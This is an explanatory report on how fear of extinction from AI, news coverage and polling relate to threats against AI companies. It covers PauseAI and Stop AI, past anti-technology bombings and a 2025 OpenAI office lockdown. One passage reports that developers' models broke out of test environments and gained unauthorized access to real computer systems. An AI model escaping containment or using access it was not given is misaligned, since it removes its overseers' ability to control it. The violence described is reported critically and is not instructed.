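# How news coverage and public fear of AI affect threats against AI companies, and how the companies protect their staff

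## Who is threatened, and what happened before 2025

Since late 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and their staff have faced a series of threats and a few attacks. Some of the accused reportedly feared that AI would cause human extinction. Others were angry about jobs, data centers or disputes they had as customers, and in some cases illness seems to have contributed. Chief executives draw most of the attention, but researchers, office staff and security guards are also at risk.

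### What AI developers build, and why some people fear it

An AI developer is a company that builds leading AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known. These companies train very large neural networks on text and other data, then sell them as chatbots, programming tools and agents that carry out work on a computer. Several also aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system as capable as a person at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than any person.

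Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans or permanently ends human control of the future. The argument for it starts with training. Developers use training to shape a model's behavior instead of writing its aims line by line, and nobody can yet reliably predict from the finished network what it will pursue in a new situation. A model good enough at AI research could also help build a better model, which could build a better one still, so abilities might grow faster than anyone could check them. If the resulting system pursued something incompatible with human survival, people might be too slow or too easily outwitted to stop it.

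People who accept this argument differ widely in how sure they are. The organizers of a march in Washington write in *March to Stop Superintelligence* that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. The campaign group Stop AI argues that no experiment could show that an AGI will never want something that leads to human extinction, so nobody should ever build one. Few technologies could meet that standard of proof, and many researchers who take the danger seriously think that testing and further research can reduce it.

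Some of the companies' own leaders make a milder version of the claim. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They usually justify building the technology anyway by arguing that somebody will build it, and that the world is better off if developers who worry about safety are among the leaders. Anthropic has made this argument most explicitly. Critics suspect a commercial motive, since talk of enormous power advertises the product and may lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Campaigners who fear extinction from AI regularly quote the heads of AI companies in support.

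### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two campaign groups come up repeatedly in accounts of the recent cases. Joep Meindertsma founded one of them, PauseAI, in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that the group's name was inspired by an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is now its largest single funder. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to work on the most advanced models "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". It does not object to AI as such, and uses AI models to translate its website. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organization.

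People who join a PauseAI protest agree to a code of conduct. They promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, to obey the law, and to report threatening behavior to organizers or the police. The code's stated reason for avoiding aggression is that violence "is the quickest way to undermine our message". Under the heading "Action over doom", PauseAI also asks protesters to focus on solutions, to make the atmosphere more hopeful.

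Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown them out because they wanted to break the law as a tactic. Stop AI also demands more than PauseAI does. It wants a permanent ban on AGI and the destruction of every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), AI safety campaigners had mostly worked from the inside, with laboratories and think tanks, whereas Stop AI's approach resembles that of British environmental groups such as Just Stop Oil.

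In its written proposal, Stop AI promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. It relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which found that peaceful campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones and that campaigns involving 3.5% of the population very often win. Chenoweth studied attempts to overthrow governments or drive out occupiers, so the figures apply only loosely to a campaign to ban a technology. In the same proposal, the group tells readers that a criminal record does not matter if everyone is dead, and urges them to do everything possible "short of violence". The main reason it gives for avoiding violence is that violence does not work.

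In November 2025, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. The man accused of attacking Altman's home in April 2026 had used both groups' online forums. Both groups condemned that attack and said the man had never been a member. Stop AI also said it had removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

### From news coverage to a threat

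News coverage could, in principle, lead to threats in stages. Reports, books and videos expose the public to the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Some people come to believe it, and the issue may gain salience, meaning that people think about it more, whatever their opinion of it. A few of those who believe the claim develop a personal grievance against particular companies or executives. Very few of those people make a threat or plan an attack, usually as lone actors, meaning people who plan or commit violence without direction from a group.

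Companies and police then respond in several ways. Executive protection covers guards, secure travel and home security for senior staff. Protective intelligence means collecting and assessing information about possible attackers to prevent harm. Behavioral threat assessment means judging whether someone is moving toward violence from their conduct over time, not just their words.

Evidence about one step of this path does not establish what happens at the next. A poll can show that a belief has spread, but not that it moved anyone to violence. The number of people also falls steeply along the path, so it is important to consider the base rate, which is how common something is in the whole population. If millions of people hold a belief and a handful of them attack someone, knowing that a person holds the belief barely helps identify who is dangerous. Not every threat begins with fear of extinction,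 and attacks themselves become news.

Much of the public argument also conflates several kinds of conduct that the law and security staff treat differently. PauseAI's first demonstration, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, was lawful protest. Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and peacefully to press a demand. Stop AI announced a sit-in of this kind for October 21, 2024, at the entrance to OpenAI's office. An organizer wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the group refuses to work with any activist who has other plans. A blockade can make a company lose a working day, and may lead to arrests, without putting anyone in physical danger.

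Hostile speech includes insults, approval of violence and the wish that somebody else would commit it. After the attack on Altman's home, for instance, some people wrote online that this "should be a nightly occurrence" (Mauro Lubrano, *A Silent Escalation*, 2026). American law protects most speech of this sort unless the speaker is trying to provoke immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed.

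A threat is a stated or implied intention to harm people or property, whether or not the speaker means it or could carry it out. The criminal offense is narrower, because the US Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that prosecutors must show the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that the speaker knew others might well take the words as a threat of violence and said them anyway. The words that callers reported to police in November 2025 would be an example of a threat if a court found that the man had said them. An attack is an act against people or property, such as the attempted firebombing of Altman's home that prosecutors allege.

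Terrorism researchers also use the term "anti-technology extremism" for support for violence or sabotage against technology and the people who make it. Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies it, insists that the term does not cover people who ask for regulation or worry about jobs or extinction. He warns that treating them as a security problem would help the most radical.

### Bombs against researchers

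Violence against people who work on a feared technology is much older than today's AI companies. Ted Kaczynski, an American mathematician, carried out a bombing campaign from 1978 to 1995. The FBI traced 16 bombs to him, which killed three people and injured 23. *Unabomber Ted Kaczynski today* names many of the victims. A bomb killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer store, in 1985, and another severely injured a second computer store owner in 1987. In 1993 Kaczynski wounded David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale University, and Charles Epstein, a geneticist. The last two people he killed were an advertising executive and a timber industry lobbyist, so he did not only target people who worked with computers.

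Kaczynski set out his reasons in a 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, which the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* published in 1995. He argued that the industrial system robs people of freedom and dignity and that revolutionaries should bring it down. In a few paragraphs, he warned that people might hand over so many decisions to intelligent machines that they could no longer switch them off. This resembles the loss of control described in today's accounts of existential risk. But his main complaint was about what technology had already done to human life, and he wanted to get rid of far more than AI.

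The search for Kaczynski was the FBI's longest and most expensive manhunt, according to HISTORY.com's *Unabomber (Ted Kaczynski)* (2018). The breakthrough came in January 1996, when his brother David, who had read the manifesto, approached the FBI through a lawyer, as Time's *The Unabomber Sixteen Bombs Seventeen Years* (2013) recounts. Lubrano notes that terrorism databases have often filed Kaczynski under environmentalism. Such mislabeling is one reason nobody has a reliable count of anti-technology attacks.

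In 2011 a group calling itself Individuals Tending Towards Savagery began sending bombs to Mexican universities that worked on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. The group credited Kaczynski as an inspiration, and may have been one person posing as a group, according to Physics Today's *Nanotechnologists are targets of Unabomber copycat* (2011).

*Armed resistance* (Phillips, 2012), a feature in *Nature*, gives the fullest account of the attacks. The first bomb, in April 2011, was meant for the head of engineering and nanotechnology at a university in Tultitlán but wounded a security guard. On August 8 a parcel reached the computer scientist Armando Herrera Corral at the Mexico City campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology and Higher Education. He was a little nervous about it and asked a colleague, the robotics researcher Alejandro Aceves López,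 to open it. The explosion pierced Aceves's lung and left Herrera with burns and a burst eardrum. The bombers claimed responsibility the next day in a 5,500-word text that named five more researchers at the institute as likely targets. In November they sent an incendiary device to Greenpeace Mexico, an organization they considered too soft.

Their stated fears were partly about runaway technology. Reason's *Anti-Nanotech Terrorism by "Individuals Tending Toward the Savage"* quotes an Associated Press report that the group's manifesto described particles reproducing uncontrollably and forming a "gray goo" that would end life on Earth. In a 1986 book, the engineer Eric Drexler had raised the idea of self-replicating machines getting out of control. The bombers also wrote about pollution from nanoparticles and blamed technology and civilization as a whole for environmental disaster.

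Little suggests that frightening headlines led to these attacks by alarming the whole population. Phillips cites an analysis of 22 surveys from the United States, Canada, Europe and Japan in which more than half of respondents, on average, said they knew "nothing at all" about nanotechnology. The surveys left out Mexico, but Europe had its own attacks, including an attempted bombing of IBM's nanotechnology laboratory near Zurich in 2010, so a technology that most people had barely heard of could still attract bombers. Mexican intelligence services believed that the bombers in Mexico were mainly young and well educated, and the bombers' texts were full of references to English-language works. News coverage may have contributed indirectly. Phillips suggests that reports of looming climate disaster had drawn some radical activists toward the view that industrial civilization must end. Miguel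 Méndez Rojas, a nanotechnology researcher, put more weight on poverty, political upheaval and the drug wars, which had killed about 55,000 people since 2006.

Some Mexican scientists blamed lawful critics for stoking fear, especially the ETC Group, a Canadian nonprofit that wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology research and had publicized the gray goo scenario. Its Latin America director, Silvia Ribeiro, denied any link with the bombers and condemned them. She complained that the bombers had helped the industry by turning the debate into a choice between nanotechnology and the bomb. Universities brought in sniffer dogs, car checks and escorts for visitors. At least ten campuses received bomb threats, some perhaps from copycats. Herrera left his post as head of the institute's technology park. Enrollment in nanotechnology programs across Mexico still rose, from 500 students in 2011 to 800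 in 2012.

### The killing of Brian Thompson

On December 4, 2024, Luigi Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a Manhattan hotel, hours before Thompson was to host an investor conference. Police arrested Mangione five days later in Pennsylvania. By his own written account, he was not acting on any group's orders. The killing had nothing to do with fear of technology, but it changed how American boards of directors thought about their executives' safety.

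In August 2026 Mangione admitted the shooting in federal court and pleaded guilty to two stalking charges. Miller (2026), in *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*, reports that he faces up to life in prison and that the federal judge is due to sentence him on December 18. New York's separate murder case is still open. His lawyers want the state court to dismiss it because he has already pleaded guilty over the same killing.

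Companies reacted within weeks. The restaurant chain Chipotle gave its chief executive personal security at the end of 2024, citing the murder and "generalized threatening public discourse" in its explanation to shareholders. Glen Kucera of the security company Allied Universal said in *Fear sweeps the C-suite* (Gerut, 2025) that executive protection "changed on December 4". Kucera's company sells guards, so he had a commercial interest in saying this, but other evidence also suggests a change. In a 2025 survey of 291 companies by Goldman Sachs Ayco, the bank's financial planning arm, 27% provided personal security for their chief executive, well above the share two years earlier. Two further shootings, in July and September 2025, probably account for part of that rise.

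Public sympathy for the killer alarmed security staff too. Decks of cards picturing other executives circulated on social media in the weeks after the shooting. By August 2026 supporters had given more than $1.5 million to Mangione's legal defense, according to a volunteers' website cited in WNYC's *Mangione pleads guilty in federal court, leaving fate of state trial uncertain* (2026). Many of them saw him as a vigilante against an unfair health care system. His example also reached people with other grievances. Months before the attack on Altman's home, the man accused of it had reportedly talked on a podcast about "Luigi'ing" chief executives.

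## What the public hears and believes about extinction from AI

Most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI, and many of them think it could end humanity, though other worries about AI are more common. The claim that AI could cause extinction comes mainly from people who build AI or campaign against it, and news organizations sometimes distort it in their reporting. Few people rank AI among the issues that matter most to them.

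### From a magazine article to a mass audience

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Time published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky had warned about AI for about two decades, mostly to readers who already followed the subject. In Time, he told a general audience that the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter was not nearly enough. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that violated the halt. He meant action by states under an international agreement, not by private citizens, but critics have quoted the passage ever since.

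The statement that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed two months later came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Hundreds of researchers signed it too, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The subject soon came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street, as *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how societies assess extreme risks, recounts. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center's warning in a speech to the European Parliament, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*

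Much of the early coverage was hostile to the idea that AI could cause extinction. *Big bang, low bar* cites an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk". Academic reviewers have also had doubts. Bareis and colleagues examined 81 peer-reviewed papers and found a fragmented debate with many bold claims and often little to support them, according to *AI going rogue?* (2026), Human-IST's summary of their review.

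Campaigners then tried to reach a wider public. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 AI safety groups were recruiting online content creators to spread warnings. It added that most experts in universities and industry saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity.

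Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had also begun to quit or go public with their concerns, as Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported in February 2026. That summer, both companies announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. PBS said this had prompted concern about models going rogue. The news gave the public a concrete example of developers losing control of a model, although nobody suggested that those models could have killed anyone.

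### Coxon and Hubinger

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in posts on X. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people who develop AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

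Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting models to do what their developers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He said that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Hubinger also conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

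Hubinger stressed that the risk from current models was low, and said he was worried about superintelligence arising when AI systems help to build ever more capable successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. His colleague Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, agreed that developers thought their technology could cause human extinction, and named commercial pressure as one reason they kept developing it. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks.

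Coxon's posts had drawn 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so fewer people than that read the posts. Coxon gave interviews the same day, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Fortune (2026) called his warning perhaps the first about AI to reach the mainstream.

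Little in the argument was new. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, pointed out that Anthropic's own founders had left OpenAI over safety concerns. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* said the difference this time was the size of the reaction and the seniority of the people who joined in. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that month that the moment called for extreme caution, because AI systems would increasingly drive their own development. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave business reporters a reason to follow the story.

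### Who makes the claim, and what the press adds

Company leaders, researchers and campaigners all tell the public that AI could cause extinction, but their claims differ. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that building superintelligence with current methods would cause extinction. Hubinger gave a probability above one in ten. Company leaders tend to describe a danger that careful developers can manage.

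Researchers as a group put the risk lower than most of the people who make headlines. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer to one question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the online panic in September began when millions discovered that researchers routinely discuss such odds. These numbers are personal judgments that nobody can calculate from past cases, and two people with the same evidence may differ by a factor of ten.

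The press amplified the September claim, mainly by repeating it and placing it prominently. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, complained that two of the three big American networks had opened their evening programs with "hysterical fears", while CBS let viewers decide for themselves. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticizes the mainstream media, but his account of what led the news agrees with other reports. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) also described "massive media coverage", alongside doubts from the White House and technology critics about the motives behind the warnings. Viewers therefore heard the claim together with rebuttals, including President Trump's view that fear of extinction was a "hoax".

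Some headlines also changed what people had said. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined statements by two people. The date came from Coxon, who was describing what his colleagues thought possible, and the number came from Hubinger, who was speaking of the next ten years. Neither had made the combined prediction, which shortened Hubinger's ten-year period by more than half. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) attributed the number correctly but left out the time limit. Neither headline included Hubinger's reassurance about current models.

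Systematic studies of AI coverage are mostly older, and they do not show that the press focuses heavily on extinction. The 2025 study *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* compared coverage across countries and found that it emphasized socioeconomic and environmental risks most. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites the institute's 2018 study of British media, in which nearly 60% of articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

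Studies of the months after ChatGPT's release found more dramatic coverage. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes research that found British headlines from early 2023 were often sensational and tended toward warnings. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found that all three newspapers it studied commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. None of these studies measured coverage in September 2026, which may have been quite different.

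### How many people believe it

Pollsters have asked Americans about extinction from AI in at least four ways. In October 2025, a YouGov survey for Yahoo News asked how likely it was that "AI will destroy humanity", according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The following spring, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a poll of registered voters about extinction. A week after Coxon resigned, a Public First poll for Politico asked about degrees of risk, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about people's concern.

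| Reported by | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmarterArticles | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Anadolu Agency | September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
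| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, 2026 | Adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |

Depending on the question, between about a quarter and three quarters of Americans seem to fear extinction from AI. Much of this range probably comes from the wording. People can be "concerned" about something they think very unlikely, such as a house fire, and the words "could potentially" make it even easier to agree. The Argument's question is narrower, since someone might think AI will "destroy" humanity by ruining human life without killing everyone. "Moderate" risk is vague too. A respondent who shared Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction might reasonably have called that risk moderate or significant.

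The samples and dates also differ, so wording cannot explain all the differences in the results. Two of the polls took place after Coxon's resignation, but no pollster asked any of the four questions both before and after it, so the polls do not measure how much the September coverage changed belief in extinction. Quinnipiac did repeat a more general question. In late September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, so the coverage does not seem to have made people more negative about AI in general.

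Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had already worsened earlier in the year, after two years of improvement, with the sharpest change among young adults.

People may also answer questions about the distant future without holding firm views. In the YouGov survey for Yahoo News, 60% thought AI would likely become advanced enough to help solve problems such as curing cancer and stopping climate change, Android Central reported. At least 13% must therefore have thought that both this and the destruction of humanity were likely. The two are compatible, but some respondents may only have been agreeing that AI would be very powerful.

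In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about the Center for AI Safety's statement, and 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. These figures are weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is, since it makes sense to guard against even a small chance of a very great loss.

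Headlines about polls can also exaggerate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on the Politico poll, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but people can see a moderate risk without being terrified. Still, more respondents supported pausing development (48%) than continuing it (31%). About half thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

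### Belief and salience

The Argument's poll is unusually useful because it measured how important voters considered AI as well as whether they thought it likely to cause extinction. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, while only about 2% thought extinction likely and included it.

Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argued that the danger stays theoretical for people who do not see its effects in their own lives. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would change that. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) offered a similar explanation in September. It said most people found AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many who built it or used it obsessively feared it could severely damage or destroy humanity.

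The poll predates Coxon's resignation by three months, so the issue may have become more salient since. The coverage upset some people. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who stopped in her tracks when she read the warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's elementary school. We can't tell from such accounts how many people reacted this way.

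The 2% overlap in The Argument's poll represents over three million people, since the United States has more than 170 million registered voters. The base rate problem therefore applies even to people who rank AI as a top issue.

### Jobs, data centers, children and the companies

Other worries about AI are more widespread than fear of extinction. YouGov asked Americans about the effects of technology in general, and 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about personal privacy and 79% about children's development. Some people who worry about AI harming humanity are thinking of humans misusing it rather than of AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

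The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 about AI's effects over the next ten years. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported the same pattern from an April Fox News poll, in which 63% of voters said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation.

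People are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to worry about losing their own. When Annenberg asked in February and March, 29% were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, although 30% of respondents were not working. Around the same time, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

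Opposition to data centers has grown fastest. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people who opposed new data centers "in your area" rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, and the share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. Most respondents took part in both rounds, and their answers shifted by a similar amount, so a change in who answered cannot explain the increase. Meanwhile, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country did not rise.

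People who oppose AI data centers mostly give local and practical reasons. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, and Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that opponents most often cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%). Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes, counted 142 local opposition groups in 24 states in its first report, published in 2025. Such groups can form and grow even if no member has a view about superintelligence.

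Many Americans also distrust the companies and their leaders. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. According to Axios, AI developers worry that the public dislikes AI and "despises data centers". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's share prospectus would list public antipathy as a key risk.

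Many people hold several of these worries at once. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots set out to kill everybody. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, and 64% said that AI was developing "too fast". About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Theusch could have given all three of these answers even if he had worried only about his job.

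### Does hearing the claim change what people believe?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect of headlines about AI in three online experiments in 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The experiments included 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States, divided into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. The fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison.

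Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. When participants answered on a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and reading about extinction did not consistently reduce their concern about the immediate harms.

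That last finding counters the common criticism that extinction coverage distracts people from problems AI already causes, but it applies only to individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments do not show whether such coverage diverts regulators' attention or funders' money.

A second study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), examined a much more intensive form of exposure. On March 11, 2026, Soares spoke about his book for 13 minutes at Harvard University, then answered questions for about 50 minutes, first from the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then from the audience. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies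 proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and six lowered it. Those who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates most, by 12 percentage points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Confidence in the answers also rose, especially among those new to the subject.

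People who choose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Even before the talk, their average estimate was about three times the average in the 2023 survey of researchers, although the added assumption about unimpeded companies may have raised it. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Soares also coauthored the study of his own event. The safest conclusion is that an hour of argument can shift some people's views by the end of the evening, but whether the change lasts is unknown.

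Neither study asked participants how they felt about AI companies or their staff. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including support for regulation, willingness to sign a petition and feelings toward AI. Kestin and Soares asked only about probability, confidence and priorities. Someone who becomes more worried might sign a petition, join a lawful protest, blame an executive or do nothing.

The studies were also far too small to detect a rare effect. If coverage led one reader in 100,000 to make a threat, a sample of 10,800 would most likely include no one who did, even if every participant had read the alarming headlines. Experiments like these can show that exposure changes average beliefs a little, but to learn whether it contributes to threats, researchers have to start with people who have made them.

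## Two cases in which fear of extinction was the reported motive

In two cases, a man who reportedly feared extinction from AI was suspected of threatening or attacking people at OpenAI. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, disappeared in November 2025 after callers warned the police about him. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, has pleaded not guilty to attempting to murder Sam Altman in April 2026. There is no public report of a conviction in either case.

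### Kirchner's break with Stop AI

According to Kahan (2026), a Hebrew article on the news site ynet, Kirchner was a 27-year-old electrical engineering technician. Before Stop AI existed, he ran social media accounts and organized protests under the name "No AGI". PauseAI US worked with him on one demonstration outside OpenAI's offices, in February 2024. He met some of his later colleagues on PauseAI's Discord server.

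Kirchner's stated reasons went beyond extinction. In a 2024 Stop AI press release, he said he would find "life not worth living" if AI replaced people in making scientific discoveries and took their jobs, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. But people who knew him said he often talked about the possibility that AI would kill his sister. By November 2025 he was awaiting trial with two other organizers, Wynd Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of an OpenAI office that February. In a press notice about the trial, reproduced in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, he compared letting OpenAI build superintelligence to allowing "the murder [of] people I love".

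The quarrel began on Sunday, November 16, at a meeting to plan a demonstration. Kaufmyn and Matthew Hall, whom members had elected as leader less than three weeks earlier, later told a reporter that Kirchner disagreed with the others about the wording of a message and left, saying he would go ahead on his own. Hall wanted Stop AI to sound more hopeful, and thought this had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". Hall said that Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening. He said he refused because he worried about what Kirchner might spend it on, and that Kirchner then punched him several times in the head.

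Hall said that Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but exasperated by the movement's slow progress. He recalled Kirchner saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members then called the San Francisco police with concerns about what Kirchner might do, but by their account nothing came of the call. Over the next few days, Stop AI dealt with the matter privately. It kept Kirchner away from its funds and expelled him, and he agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done.

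The reporter could not reach Kirchner. Hall was the alleged victim and had argued with Kirchner about the group's direction, so he had some reason to describe him harshly. But Hall showed the reporter an emergency room discharge form, and Kaufmyn had gone to the hospital with him. Stop AI also had little to gain from announcing that its cofounder might be dangerous. The assault therefore seems likely, although Hall is the only known witness. The only evidence for the remark about nonviolence is Hall's memory.

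### The lockdown of November 21, 2025

Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, November 21, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. The group had been in contact with him the evening before and had not thought him an immediate danger. It had invited the press to hear him and the other defendants speak on the courthouse steps at 8 a.m. When he missed a hearing in the blockade case, members went to his home and found it unlocked and empty. He had taken his bicycle but left his laptop and phone. The group then called the police again and warned security staff at the major AI developers.

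Shortly before 11 a.m., a 911 caller told San Francisco police about a man allegedly making threats near OpenAI's offices. In an archived recording of police radio, a speaker named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons to target other OpenAI sites. Goldman later reported that, according to the callers, Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI told its employees in San Francisco to stay inside. A member of its communications team wrote on Slack that Kirchner had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been on site before. The team also posted three pictures of him. Later, a senior member of the security team wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity" and that the measures were a precaution while the assessment continued. The company told employees to take off their badges when they left the building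 and to avoid wearing its logo, the only signs by which a stranger could recognize ordinary staff.

It is unclear whether Kirchner ever threatened anyone at OpenAI. Stop AI wrote afterward that it was unaware of any specific threat, but that Kirchner's behavior and his rejection of nonviolence had made Hall afraid Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI developers. As of Thursday evening, the group did not believe he owned a weapon or had the means to acquire one.

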